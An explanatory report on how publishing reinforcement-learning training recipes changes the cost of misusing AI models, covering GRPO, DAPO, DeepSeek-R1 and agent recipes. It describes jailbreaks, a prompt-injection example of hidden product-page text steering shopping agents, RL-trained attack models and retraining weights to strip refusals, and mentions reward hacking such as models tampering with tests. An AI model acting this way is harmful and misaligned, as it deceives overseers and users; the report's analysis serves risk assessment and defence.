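# How open release of training recipes affects the cost of misusing AI models

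## What a training recipe is and how it differs from a model's weights

A training recipe is the code, data, settings and practical know-how a group needs to repeat the training of an AI model. The weights are the numbers the model learns during training, billions of them in a current language model, and they determine how it responds to text. Anyone with the weights can run and alter the model, while someone with the recipe can train a similar one if they have enough computers. A developer can publish either one without the other.

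Most "open" releases of language models have included only the weights. In early 2025, several groups began to publish complete training recipes for large-scale reinforcement learning, a method that the leading laboratories had kept largely to themselves. DAPO, from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, was an early example. Such releases let outside researchers study the method, but they also make it available to people who want to attack AI systems or remove their safeguards, and to people who defend those systems.

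### How a model learns

Training begins with pretraining, in which the developer adjusts the model's weights step by step so that it better predicts each next word, or part of a word, in an enormous body of text. The result is a base model, which can continue a passage fluently but has not been specifically trained to answer questions or refuse them. All later training is called post-training. It includes fine-tuning, in which the developer trains the model to imitate a smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions paired with good answers.

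Reinforcement learning (RL), another form of post-training, can work without good answers for the model to imitate. For example, the model might attempt the problem "How many positive whole numbers divide 360?" eight times. The attempts differ because the model picks its words partly at random. A small program compares the last line of each attempt with the right answer, 24. If two attempts are right, they score 1, the other six score 0, and the average is 0.25. The training code then adjusts the weights to make the two right attempts, each 0.75 above the average, more likely, and the six wrong ones, each 0.25 below it, a little less likely. It repeats this process for thousands of problems. Nobody has to show the model how to count divisors, but the model does have to get the answer right some of the time.

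Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used RL method, scores each attempt against other attempts at the same task. When all eight attempts are right, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) explains that the developers of Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, removed problems that their model already solved too often. The paper also describes the two parts of an RL training system, a generator that produces the attempts and a trainer that updates the model. The generator uses most of the time and energy.

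An RL environment is a set of tasks with automatic scoring. The training loop is not specific to mathematics. A developer can replace the answer-checker with a program that tests code, and an attacker can use one that scores whether another AI system has given in to an attack.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) estimates that training its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips, with about 47 days for the base model and nine for post-training. At $2 per chip-hour, the total is $2.75 million. This figure mostly covers applying a recipe that already worked. It excludes substantial changes of method and new research ideas, which would have lengthened the schedule.

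### What a developer can release

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review to which more than 100 experts contributed, ranks the options for releasing a model from least to most open. At the least open level, outsiders cannot use the model at all. Next come access through an application, access through a programming interface, and fine-tuning through that interface, all of which leave the weights with the owner. Then come downloadable weights, and finally weights, data and code together. The ranking has no level for a developer who publishes the recipe but keeps the weights. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) instead treats weights, data and pipeline separately, so that each can be open or closed. "Pipeline" means the code and whatever else an outsider needs to understand how the developer built the model. This scheme includes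 closed weights with an open recipe, though the paper lists no notable model in that category.

Split more finely, the pieces look like this:

| What the developer releases | What it consists of | What the recipient can do |
|---|---|---|
| Access to a service | An application or programming interface to a model on the owner's machines | Send requests, and sometimes fine-tune on the owner's terms |
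| Weights | The learned numbers, with enough code to run them | Run, inspect, copy and retrain the model |
| Training code | Programs that prepare data and update the weights | Apply the same procedure to another model |
| Data and environments | Texts, example answers, tasks with their scoring | Train on the same material, or search it for flaws |
| Settings and logs | Learning rates, batch sizes, records of how the run went | Skip much trial and error, and check whether a rerun is on course |
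| Intermediate versions (checkpoints) | Weights saved partway through training | Restart from the middle of the run |

The last four rows make up the recipe. Checkpoints are a borderline case, since each one is itself a set of weights, but people use them as they use the rest of a recipe, to redo parts of the training. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), for example, avoided running the first stage of training for OLMo 2 1B, a small model, by downloading the checkpoint the Allen Institute had saved at the end of that stage (step 1,907,359). It then ran the next stage with the institute's published settings and some substituted data, followed by fine-tuning and RL.

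Training is not deterministic, so even a complete recipe, run with the same code on the same data, produces somewhat different weights. *OPEN-1B* (2026) therefore argues that even models with public training processes are not fully reproducible. This hardly matters to someone who only wants a model with similar abilities, but it is a serious defect for a scientist or customer who wants to verify what a developer did, and Zingg and colleagues build much of their case on it.

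The label "open source" does not reliably indicate whether a model's training recipe has been released. Many models with the label come with weights but not the materials a user would need to rebuild them. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition for software, accepts detailed information about training data in place of the data itself. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) describes this choice as still contested.

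### Weights without the recipe, and the reverse

In August 2025 OpenAI released the weights of two reasoning models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, for anyone to download. The smaller one runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the architecture in detail. On reinforcement learning, it says only that the techniques resemble those used for o3, then the company's closed reasoning model, and that the problems came from coding, mathematics, science "and more". Interconnects' *gpt-oss* noted that OpenAI published neither the training data nor the training code. Someone who downloads the weights can run and retrain the model without knowing how OpenAI trained it to reason.

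In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and outlined the algorithm but, Fortune (2025) reported, withheld the full recipe and the datasets. Other groups began trying to reproduce the missing parts almost immediately. Within months, *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) surveyed these replications and found that they had reached comparable performance with similar procedures and open data.

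Releasing a recipe without the weights is rarer and, so far, has happened only on a small scale. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) released its training code, its configurations and the programs that generate its tasks. It withheld its fine-tuned adapters, which are small files of extra weights that modify a public model of at most 8 billion parameters. *SwaFlow* (2026), a suite of experimental language models, published the settings but not the weights for some of its fine-tuning runs. How much protection withholding the weights gives depends on the cost of repeating the run, which is low for fine-tuning a small model but high for a run like Olmo 3's, whatever the developer has published.

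### Jailbreaks, prompt injections and adaptive attacks

A jailbreak is a prompt meant to get round a model's safety rules, for instance by presenting a forbidden request as role-play. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) measures the effect of jailbreaks by having testers make a hazardous request plainly, then in disguise, and check whether the system behaves worse when the request is disguised.

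In a prompt injection, the attacker is usually someone other than the user. They hide instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page or an email, to make the model act against the user. Zingg and colleagues give the example of a vendor whose product page contains hidden text that makes shopping agents buy the more expensive item. The user is the victim in that case and has good reason to want a fix, whereas a person who jailbreaks a model doesn't want one, and the victims may be people who have never used the model.

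Researchers express the strength of an attack as an attack success rate, which means little unless they also say what they are counting. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*, put the success of sophisticated attackers at about half when they had ten tries. If the tries were independent, that would be roughly 7% per try. (The update uses "prompt injection" for any input designed to circumvent safeguards, which takes in jailbreaks too.)

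An adaptive attack is one that the attacker adjusts to the particular defence it faces. A developer can train a model to withstand every attack text on a fixed list without making it much safer against somebody who keeps looking for new wording. One way to adapt is to train a second model to search for that wording. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) includes small models that write attack texts, each trained against a specific defended target. The researchers released these models together with the defence. In their experiments, the attack models did not readily carry over to frontier models, but the researchers acknowledged that someone could use them as a starting point.

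### Two routes to misuse

A published recipe could help a wrongdoer in two different ways. One is to train an attacking model against a closed service. The wrongdoer takes a modest open-weight model and uses RL to make it better at writing jailbreaks or injections, scoring it by how the service responds. The service's owner keeps the service's weights and can watch the traffic, block accounts and change the system. The target is also more than a bare model. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines a closed model as a hidden procedure that may involve several language models, with further processing before and after them.

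The other route is to retrain a downloaded model until it stops refusing or becomes better at something harmful. No owner can block this retraining. Bengio and colleagues point out that nobody can recall weights after release, and that a developer's later fixes reach only the users who choose to install them. Money, skill and the model itself still limit the wrongdoer. Zingg and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning cannot raise a model's capabilities arbitrarily far beyond those it gained in its initial training.

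In both routes, the attacker uses downloadable weights, either building a tool from them or misusing the weights themselves. Without weights to apply a recipe to, the attacker would have to start with pretraining, the most expensive stage. The harm that an RL recipe can do therefore depends heavily on which weights are already available.

A recipe can also reveal weaknesses in the model it produced. According to Zingg and colleagues, an attacker who has the training data can identify the languages that safety training covered thinly, and knowing how a developer filters data helps an attacker write poisoned text that passes the filter. This danger is narrower because it concerns one model and its successors, whereas a general RL method works on any model whose weights the attacker holds.

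Assessing any of these means estimating its marginal risk, which is the risk that a release adds to what people could already do with existing models and tools. OpenAI assessed this before releasing gpt-oss-120b. Its staff fine-tuned versions of the model for biological misuse, which they did not release, and compared them with open models already available. On most of the tests, at least one existing, unmodified model came close to the misuse-tuned gpt-oss, and OpenAI concluded that the release would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology. Bengio and colleagues describe a weakness in this approach, which is that several releases that each add a little risk can together add a lot. What people could already do is even harder to determine for recipes, because it depends on earlier recipes, partial descriptions like DeepSeek's, and the expertise of anyone a wrongdoer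 could hire.

The question about open recipes is which barriers to misuse they lower, for whom and by how much, and what defenders gain from the same release. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) proposes describing a potential attacker by six attributes: technical skill, prior knowledge of the field in question, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A recipe replaces some of the skill and saves time, especially by helping an attacker avoid the failed runs its developers went through. It doesn't provide chips or knowledge of a field such as virology. A state laboratory with its own RL engineers would gain little from a recipe, and a lone amateur might be unable to use it. It would probably most help competent programmers who have some money but no experience of RL at scale.

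Many defenders also fit that description. Developers already practise adversarial training, in which they generate attacks on their own model and train it to resist them. They can generate adaptive attacks with the same RL loop that attackers use, and a published recipe lets university groups and small companies run that loop too. People who argue over open release disagree about whether published recipes help defenders more than they help attackers.

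## Inside an open reinforcement learning pipeline

An RL pipeline consists of a starting model, a set of tasks, a way to generate and score attempts, a rule for updating the weights, and software that moves attempts and weights between machines. Published recipes differ mainly in their tasks and update rules, but other groups that try to run them struggle mostly with the software and missing data.

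### From a starting model to a scored attempt

A developer can apply RL to a base model or to one that has already had some post-training. DeepSeek started from a base model when it trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1. During training, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a set of 30 problems with whole-number answers, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

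The starting model can matter more than the recipe. *TMAX* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026) trained agents that operate a computer through terminal commands and tested them on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of hard command-line tasks. Qwen 3.5 9B, an open-weight model from Alibaba with 9 billion parameters, solved 20.5% of the tasks before this training and 29.6% after it. The older Qwen 3 8B reached only 6.4%, even with a round of fine-tuning first. Someone with the recipe but only the older weights would have ended up with a much weaker agent than the newer model was before this training.

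Each task needs a result that a program can check, so DeepSeek excluded mathematical proofs, whose correctness is hard to determine automatically. Even with ordinary answers, a program may fail to recognise that two expressions are equal. *DAPO* (2025) avoided this by using a language model to rewrite problems so that every answer was a whole number. One problem had the answer 11 − 2√6. In the rewritten version, the solver is given the form k − m√n and must find k + m + n, which is 19.

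The model then attempts each task several times. One round of DAPO's training included 16 attempts at each of 512 problems, or 8,192 in total, and each attempt could run to 20,480 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). In each attempt, a terminal agent instead issues a command, reads the computer's output and issues another, up to 64 times in the training that Ivison and colleagues ran.

DeepSeek rewarded R1-Zero for correct answers and for using the proper markers to separate its reasoning from its answer. It decided against using a neural network to judge the reasoning, because a model in training can learn to produce outputs that such a judge rates highly but that aren't good, which researchers call reward hacking. A fixed rule is harder to exploit only if it is strict enough, and rules that weren't strict enough became a serious problem for terminal agents.

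### The update

GRPO converts the scores into an advantage for each attempt, a number that determines how strongly the update makes that attempt more or less likely. For a group of G attempts at one task, with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of attempt i is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

In the earlier example, two of eight attempts to count the divisors of 360 were right, so the mean was 0.25. The standard deviation is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, about 0.433. Each right attempt therefore has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. Other results for a group of eight look like this:

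| Right attempts out of 8 | Advantage of each right attempt | Advantage of each wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none |

When all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the group, even though generating it took as much compute as any other. (The standard deviation is also zero, so training code usually adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.) In the TMAX training, roughly 40% of groups contained no successes.

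Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to rare results, such as a single success on a hard problem. For one of the TMAX models, the developers subtracted the mean but skipped this division, according to the settings in *tmax 8b* from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). A single success in eight attempts would then have an advantage of 0.875 instead of 2.65.

The trainer often makes several updates from one round of attempts, 16 in DAPO's case, and with each update the model drifts further from the version that produced them. To limit the drift, GRPO borrows a device from an older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). For each token, the training code computes a ratio ρ, which is the token's probability under the current weights divided by its probability under the weights that generated it. The code then adjusts the weights to increase the average, over the tokens, of

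$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\ 1-\varepsilon,\ 1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

Here A is the advantage of the attempt that contains the token, ε is a small number (often 0.2), and "clip" limits ρ to the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε.

A token in one of the two right attempts has an advantage of 1.73. Before the first update, ρ is 1 and the expression equals 1.73. As the token becomes more likely, the value rises, reaching 2.08 when ρ is 1.2. It stays at 2.08 beyond that, so raising the token's probability further in that round has no benefit. For a token in a wrong attempt, lowering the probability has no further benefit once ρ falls to 0.8.

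DeepSeek's version of the objective also subtracts a penalty, multiplied by a setting called β, for moving away from a reference model. This KL penalty is named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Several later recipes leave out the penalty. The DAPO paper argues that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from its starting point anyway.

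### Moving attempts and weights between machines

The trainer has to send its new weights to the generator, which is usually a separate program. On a small cluster, the two can take turns. *Reproducing OSS Agentic-RL Recipes*, a public log by a group that tried to rerun six open recipes, describes a run on four H100 chips. In each cycle, the generator produced 256 attempts and then released its memory to the trainer, which updated the weights and sent them back. A cycle took eight or nine minutes. Much of that time was spent executing the agents' commands, which more GPUs would not have sped up.

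Larger set-ups run both programs at once. Ivison and colleagues used six machines for generating and two for training, and neither group waited for the other. As a result, the attempts come from weights that are slightly out of date. Even with identical weights, the two programs can compute slightly different probabilities for the same token, which distorts ρ. To address this, Ivison and colleagues used a variant of GRPO that excludes tokens on which the two programs differ too much, and ran the model's last layer in higher-precision arithmetic.

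The generators can even run in a different building from the trainer. In May 2025 the company Prime Intellect released INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on central machines using attempts that contributors around the world generated on their own chips. This setup created two problems that an ordinary cluster doesn't have. After an update, Prime Intellect had to send tens of gigabytes of new weights across the internet, which it did through relay servers. Contributors could also return junk or secretly use a model that needed less compute, so the company wrote a program to test whether the attempts came from the right weights. It had started from QwQ-32B, which Alibaba had already trained to reason, and the new training improved the mathematics and coding scores only slightly. Prime Intellect published the code and data along with the weights.

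### What DeepSeek disclosed and withheld

In January 2025 DeepSeek disclosed the GRPO formula, the reward rules, the prompt template and the order of R1's four training stages. DeepSeek first fine-tuned its base model on thousands of examples of long reasoning, then applied RL to problems with checkable answers, with an extra reward for reasoning in a single language. It used the resulting model to produce about 600,000 reasoning examples, added some 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other work, and fine-tuned the base model on all of them. The last stage was another round of RL, this time on requests of every kind, with rewards that included harmlessness. DeepSeek also reported that scoring individual steps of reasoning and searching through a tree of partial answers had not worked well, which may have saved other groups some time.

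The original DeepSeek paper left out most of what a person needs to run the training. The formula contains ε and β, but the paper gives no value for either. DeepSeek published no training code and none of the datasets. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, launched a project called *Open-R1* to fill these gaps. Its launch post listed what outsiders did not know: how DeepSeek had assembled its reasoning data, which settings work best for different models and sizes, and how results depend on the amounts of computing and data. A later, longer version of the DeepSeek paper supplied some of this information, including the sizes of the RL problem sets (for instance, 26,000 problems in mathematics and 15,000 in logic).

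One experiment in *DeepSeek-R1* became the standard of comparison for open recipes. DeepSeek applied large-scale RL to Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight base model from Alibaba, for more than 10,000 steps. The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero-Qwen-32B, scored 47.0% on AIME 2024. DeepSeek also fine-tuned the same base model on the 800,000 examples, with no RL. This technique, called distillation, produced a model that scored 72.6%. Once R1's weights were public, anyone could use them to generate similar examples, so the weights were more useful than the RL recipe to someone who only wanted a good 32-billion-parameter reasoning model.

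### DAPO

DAPO's developers began by running ordinary GRPO on Qwen2.5-32B. They got 30 points on AIME 2024, compared with DeepSeek's 47, and concluded that the R1 paper probably omitted important details. They found four problems and published a technique to address each.

In the early runs, the attempts within a group quickly became almost identical, and the model learned little from them because such attempts tend to succeed or fail together. The team traced the problem to the upper clipping limit. With ε at 0.2, the limit doesn't restrict a token with a probability of 0.9, because a 20% increase would already take it past 1, but a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. The limit therefore mostly holds back the unlikely choices through which a model might discover a new approach. Clip-Higher raises the upper limit to 0.28 and keeps the lower one at 0.2. The difference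 is small in a single round (0.0128 instead of 0.012), but it compounds. A token that rose to the limit every time would get from 1% to 50% in 16 rounds instead of 22.

A second problem is that as the model improves, more groups consist entirely of right answers, leaving fewer useful problems in each batch. Dynamic Sampling discards groups that are all right or all wrong and keeps generating until the batch is full. Each step then requires more attempts, but the model reached the same score sooner because it needed fewer steps.

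The third technique changes how the training code averages the loss. Ordinary GRPO averages over the tokens of each attempt and then over the attempts, so an attempt of 200 tokens has the same total weight as one of 10,000. Each token in the long attempt therefore counts for a fiftieth as much as a token in the short one. As a result, the model learned too little from long stretches of good reasoning, and the updates barely discouraged long attempts that degenerated into gibberish or repetition. *DAPO* uses a token-level loss, which averages over all the tokens in the group at once.

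Length also caused the remaining problem. The training code cut off any attempt that reached the limit and by default penalized it, even if its reasoning was sound up to that point. The team first left these attempts out of the update, which made training much steadier. The final version, Soft Overlong Punishment, applies no penalty up to 16,384 tokens, then increases it evenly to −1 at 20,480, so a right answer that takes 18,432 tokens scores 0.5 instead of 1.

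With all four techniques, the model scored 50 on AIME 2024 in half the training steps of DeepSeek's comparison model. Its three-point lead over DeepSeek's model amounts to about one problem on the 30-problem test, although the team averaged its score over 32 runs. Half the steps may not mean half the computing, because the work in each step depends on the number and length of the attempts, and DeepSeek's original paper didn't give those figures for its 32-billion-parameter run. The rise from 30 to 50 is better evidence for the techniques, because the same team measured both scores on the same base model.

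The release consisted of the training code, which builds on an open framework called verl, and the 17,000 rewritten problems. The paper gives the settings, including the learning rate and the number of warm-up steps. Other developers have since reused parts of the recipe. Ivison and colleagues use the token-level loss, and three of the six recipes in the reproduction log use its clipping limits of 0.2 and 0.28.

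### Open-Reasoner-Zero and Open-R1

*Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) used a much simpler method, with standard PPO, simple scoring rules and no KL penalty. Starting from the same base model, it outperformed DeepSeek-R1-Zero-Qwen-32B on AIME 2024, MATH500 and GPQA Diamond in a tenth of the steps, although the same caution about steps applies here. The project released its code, settings and data, along with model weights in several sizes. This kind of training can therefore work without DAPO's four techniques.

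PPO differs from GRPO in how it measures whether an attempt went better than expected. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict the final reward from the text so far, whereas GRPO compares attempts with each other. The critic is typically as large as the model itself, and DeepSeek chose GRPO to avoid the extra memory and compute.

PPO also has a setting, λ, that controls how much the final reward influences tokens that came long before it. At λ = 1, a token's advantage is the final reward minus the critic's prediction at that point (with the usual choice of not discounting later rewards). At λ = 0.95, the influence shrinks by 5% with every token, so less than 1% of it remains after 100 tokens, which is a serious handicap for a model that reasons over thousands. Most open-source versions of PPO use 0.95 as the default, but Open-Reasoner-Zero used 1. The longer version of DeepSeek's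 paper compares PPO with GRPO on mathematics problems. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with λ at 0.95 and came close to it with λ at 1. A group that didn't know to raise λ could easily have concluded that PPO doesn't work for reasoning.

Hugging Face's project set out to rebuild the whole R1 pipeline in three steps: reproduce DeepSeek's distilled models, reproduce the pure RL training of R1-Zero, and go from a base model to a finished one through several stages. *Open R1*, the project's code repository, records the completion of the first step on 26 May 2025. The team had published 350,000 examples of reasoning generated with R1, and a 7-billion-parameter model trained on them scored 52.7 on AIME 2024, against 51.3 for DeepSeek's own distilled model of that size. It scored lower than DeepSeek's model on MATH-500, with 89.0 against 93.5.

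The repository contains a working GRPO script but does not list the second or third step as complete. By April 2026, Hugging Face had not changed the code for about seven months. The first step, which the project finished, needed only R1's outputs, and anyone with the weights can produce those. Hugging Face estimated that the second step would probably require new large datasets for mathematics, reasoning and code, and DeepSeek had not released its own.

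### Agents in terminals and on software

During 2026, open recipes moved from mathematics to agents. A task for a terminal agent consists of an instruction, a container (an isolated, disposable computer environment with the files the task needs) and tests that check the container's final state. The agent may have to extract figures from a log file or configure a firewall. Developers often build bug-fixing tasks from a real bug report and the project's own tests. The agent's change has to make the failing tests pass without breaking the ones that passed before.

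Writing thousands of such tasks by hand would take too long, so the developers have language models write them. *Endless Terminals* (January 2026) had a model generate the tasks, build the containers and write the tests. OpenAI's o3 then attempted each task 16 times, and the team kept only those it solved at least once.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher on open models, announced the TMAX recipe, which he co-wrote, to newsletter readers on 22 June in *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents* (Lambert, 2026). Google's Gemini 3 Pro generated its 13,565 tasks, each from a different combination of subject, skills, difficulty and type of user. Some of the tasks concern security, and one type of user is a "red-team operator crafting an evasion payload", meaning somebody hired to test a system's defences by attacking it. The team skipped the expensive check with a stronger model because its training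 code already discards groups of attempts without a success.

That code can't detect when the agent passes a task without really doing it. In August, *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026), which credits the TMAX release as instrumental to the work, found that repairing and filtering existing tasks improved training. Ivison and colleagues then applied the idea to their own tasks, using a stronger model, GPT 5.6 Sol, to examine and repair them. The model classified the tests in 76.4% of the tasks as too weak to enforce a correct solution, and found that the container revealed the answer in 10.9%. On Terminal-Bench Lite, an easier set of tasks, training on the repaired tasks gave a score of 65.6%, compared with 59.8% for the originals. All the unrepaired tasks had been public since June, and anyone who trained on them would have rewarded some shortcuts along with the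 real solutions.

The current version of TMAX reports 33% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 for its 9-billion-parameter model, up from 27% in the first version. *SETA* (2026), another open recipe from July, reports an average of 10.7% for its own 8-billion-parameter model, 6.7% for Endless Terminals and 4.9% for a third project, OpenThoughts-Agent. Much of the gap between TMAX and the others comes from the starting model, since SETA and Endless Terminals used the older Qwen 3 8B. For a fairer comparison, Ivison and colleagues used their own training code to train Qwen 3.5 9B on each of 12 other public task sets. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the model scored 28.4% after training on Endless Terminals and 29.6% after training on TMAX, a difference well within the margin of error. Training on one set, TerminalTraj, made the model worse.

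The training carried over to software work. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real bugs from open-source projects, the TMAX model's score rose from 46.2% to 55.3%. But the recipe did little for a stronger model, Qwen 3.6 27B, which scored 43.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 before the training and 43.9% after it.

Most of Lambert's post is about another release from the same month, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai. Lambert considered it the first open-weight model that felt right as a general agent in coding tools. For someone who just wants a capable agent, downloading such a model is easier than training a small one.

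### Running someone else's recipe

A complete recipe can still fail on another group's machines. Ivison and colleagues found that their own runs often collapsed after about 300 steps, and that making the containers more reliable, without changing the algorithm, could prevent the collapse and let training continue smoothly to 1,000 steps.

The group that keeps *Reproducing OSS Agentic-RL Recipes* recorded what happened with six recipes for agents:

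| Recipe | What the agent does | Result | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endless Terminals | Administers a computer | Success on held-out tasks rose from about 15.5% to 51% | 138 of 2,492 tasks would not build |
| Echo | Works in a terminal | Baseline rose from 25.4% to 30.8%; the new method crashed at step 23 | Server error; 6,170 of 8,770 tasks unpublished |
| Coding example in slime, a training framework | Writes code | Never run | Needs an outside container service; no training data |
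| Polar | Fixes bugs | Scores went up and down; abandoned | Stuck agents, hanging updates, memory failures |
| tau-bench (retail) | Serves simulated customers | Rose from 73.9% to 79.1%; paused | About 20 minutes per step |
| Search-R1 | Answers questions with a search tool | Steady improvement | A bug in the handling of the end of an answer |

The group counted two recipes as successes, two as partial successes and two as failures. These results come from one group, which chose the recipes itself, and not all of its attempts were fair tests. It read the instructions for the slime example but never tried to run it. It tested Polar with a 4-billion-parameter model and 293 tasks, while the original used 32 billion parameters and 4,500 tasks, so the failure may have little to do with the recipe.

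For Endless Terminals, the group had 2,162 training tasks, about two-thirds of the number in the paper. It measured the improvement on tasks from the same generator and didn't run the harder Terminal-Bench. Still, using the published tasks and method, it tripled the success rate with four H100 chips and a little over three days of training.

Missing data was the hardest obstacle. Nobody can rerun Echo in full, even with good code, while most of its tasks are unpublished. Outside services also caused delays. In the tau-bench run, a language model on a remote server played the customer, and the chips the group used for generation sat almost idle while waiting for its replies. Search-R1 was the easiest of the six to run, which the group attributes to its simple environment, a search program on the same machine with no containers or remote service.

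Even there, the group found a mistake in the code. The generator did not stop when the model finished a search request or an answer, so the model kept writing and the trainer treated the extra text as part of the attempt. Nothing crashed, so a user could have trained on the faulty attempts without noticing. The group found the cause, added the missing stopping points and planned to send the correction to the framework's developers.

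## What outside researchers can study with an open pipeline

A researcher with only a model's finished weights can't find out how different training would have changed it, and usually can't tell when a behavior emerged or what caused it. Suppose a model cheats on coding tasks by tampering with the tests. With the recipe, a researcher can repair the tests, repeat the training with everything else unchanged, and see whether the cheating disappears and what else disappears with it. Checkpoints from the original run show when the cheating began. If the developer published the training data, the researcher can also search it for texts that describe the trick.

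The amount of computing needed varies widely between studies. Rerunning a training stage takes about as much as the original run, while comparing checkpoints only requires running each one on a set of questions. Much of the research below uses Olmo models, because Ai2 publishes their code, data and checkpoints.

### Searching the training data

A model is contaminated when its training data includes questions later used to test it. *The Illusion of Reasoning* (2026) used Olmo models to check a method for detecting contamination. Ai2 reports that it trained OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 on the training portion of MATH, a collection of competition problems, so a working detector should flag those problems. For Olmo 3 7B, all four of the detector's measures flagged them with high confidence. For OLMo 2 7B, two measures gave a confidence above 99%, but the other two gave only 88% and 89%. If Ai2 had kept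 its data secret, nobody outside Ai2 could have told whether the lower figures were a weakness of the detector or a correct reading of the model.

Finding a topic in the training data doesn't prove that it shaped the model. *Watch the Weights* (2025) looked in an OLMo model's weights for patterns that correspond to behaviours learned in fine-tuning, then had GPT-4o-mini classify 3,000 examples from the published post-training data. Three patterns matched material about the image generator Midjourney, which made up only about 0.1% of the examples, while none matched political content, which made up roughly 2% to 4%. To show that certain texts caused a behaviour, a researcher has to train a model without them and compare.

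### Gains that came from the base model

In 2025, researchers found that RL could improve a model's test scores even when the rewards were random. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty scoring, gives the figures for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Training with correct rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, by 29.1 percentage points, and training with random rewards raised it by 21.4. Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so most of the improvement can't have come from learning to tell right answers from wrong ones. Training with random rewards did little for Llama and OLMo 2 models, or made them worse.

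Part of the explanation is that Qwen was trained on the test problems. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the beginning of each MATH-500 problem and let them continue. Given "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B continued "it true that 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power?" and then gave the right answer, 7. When given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On LiveMathBench, whose problems appeared after Qwen2.5's release, both rates were zero. Alibaba has not published Qwen's training texts, so the researchers had to infer the contamination from the model's output.

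They also found that the base model scored much lower when they wrapped each question in the chat format than when they gave it the plain question. The model adapted to the format during RL, and much of its apparent gain only brought it back to what it could already do on plain questions.

Wu and colleagues repeated the RL training on newly generated arithmetic problems to remove the effect of memorization. Correct rewards produced steady improvement. Random rewards made training unstable and produced no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly made the model worse at mathematics.

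Contamination can't be the whole explanation, though. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, ran RL on a series of OLMo 2 7B checkpoints and tested them on newly generated problems, which the models can't have memorized. In one experiment they compared the last checkpoint of pretraining with one from slightly later, after the model had read another 5 billion tokens of more carefully chosen, task-focused text. Both checkpoints trained on exactly the same saved attempts with exactly the same random rewards, in 16 runs of 500 updates each:

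| Checkpoint that wrote the attempts | Checkpoint in training | Accuracy before | Average gain (points) | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The later checkpoint gained more from either set of attempts, so the difference must lie in the checkpoint itself. The best results are a poor guide to typical ones. In the second row, a single run gained 66.5 points, so the other 15 gained less than half a point on average. When the later checkpoint trained on its own attempts, the gains were spread over more of the runs. Random rewards therefore seem to work unpredictably, and more often for some starting models than for others, which fits the instability Wu and colleagues saw.

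A model's score before RL was also a poor guide to how much RL would help it. Two OLMo 2 checkpoints solved 3.5% of the problems before RL, but after the same RL with correct rewards, the best run from one reached 8.5% and the best run from the other 55%. Researchers could not have run this comparison with only the finished OLMo 2 weights.

Researchers still disagree about why training with random rewards produces gains. One group attributes them to the clipping in GRPO, which it thinks favours whatever the model already tends to do. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that updates under random rewards mainly change how widely the model spreads its choices. Either way, a group that tests a new RL method only on Qwen2.5 and MATH-500 can easily mistake recall for better reasoning.

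### Which claims about DeepSeek-R1 held up

That problem affects many attempts to reproduce DeepSeek-R1, because most of them started from Qwen2.5. The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* lists five projects, including DAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero, that applied RL to Qwen2.5-32B and scored between 48.1 and 60.4 on AIME 2024, compared with 47.0 for DeepSeek's own run. The projects used different data and versions of the algorithm, so DeepSeek's central claim, that RL with simple rewards can teach a base model to reason at length, doesn't depend on an undisclosed detail.

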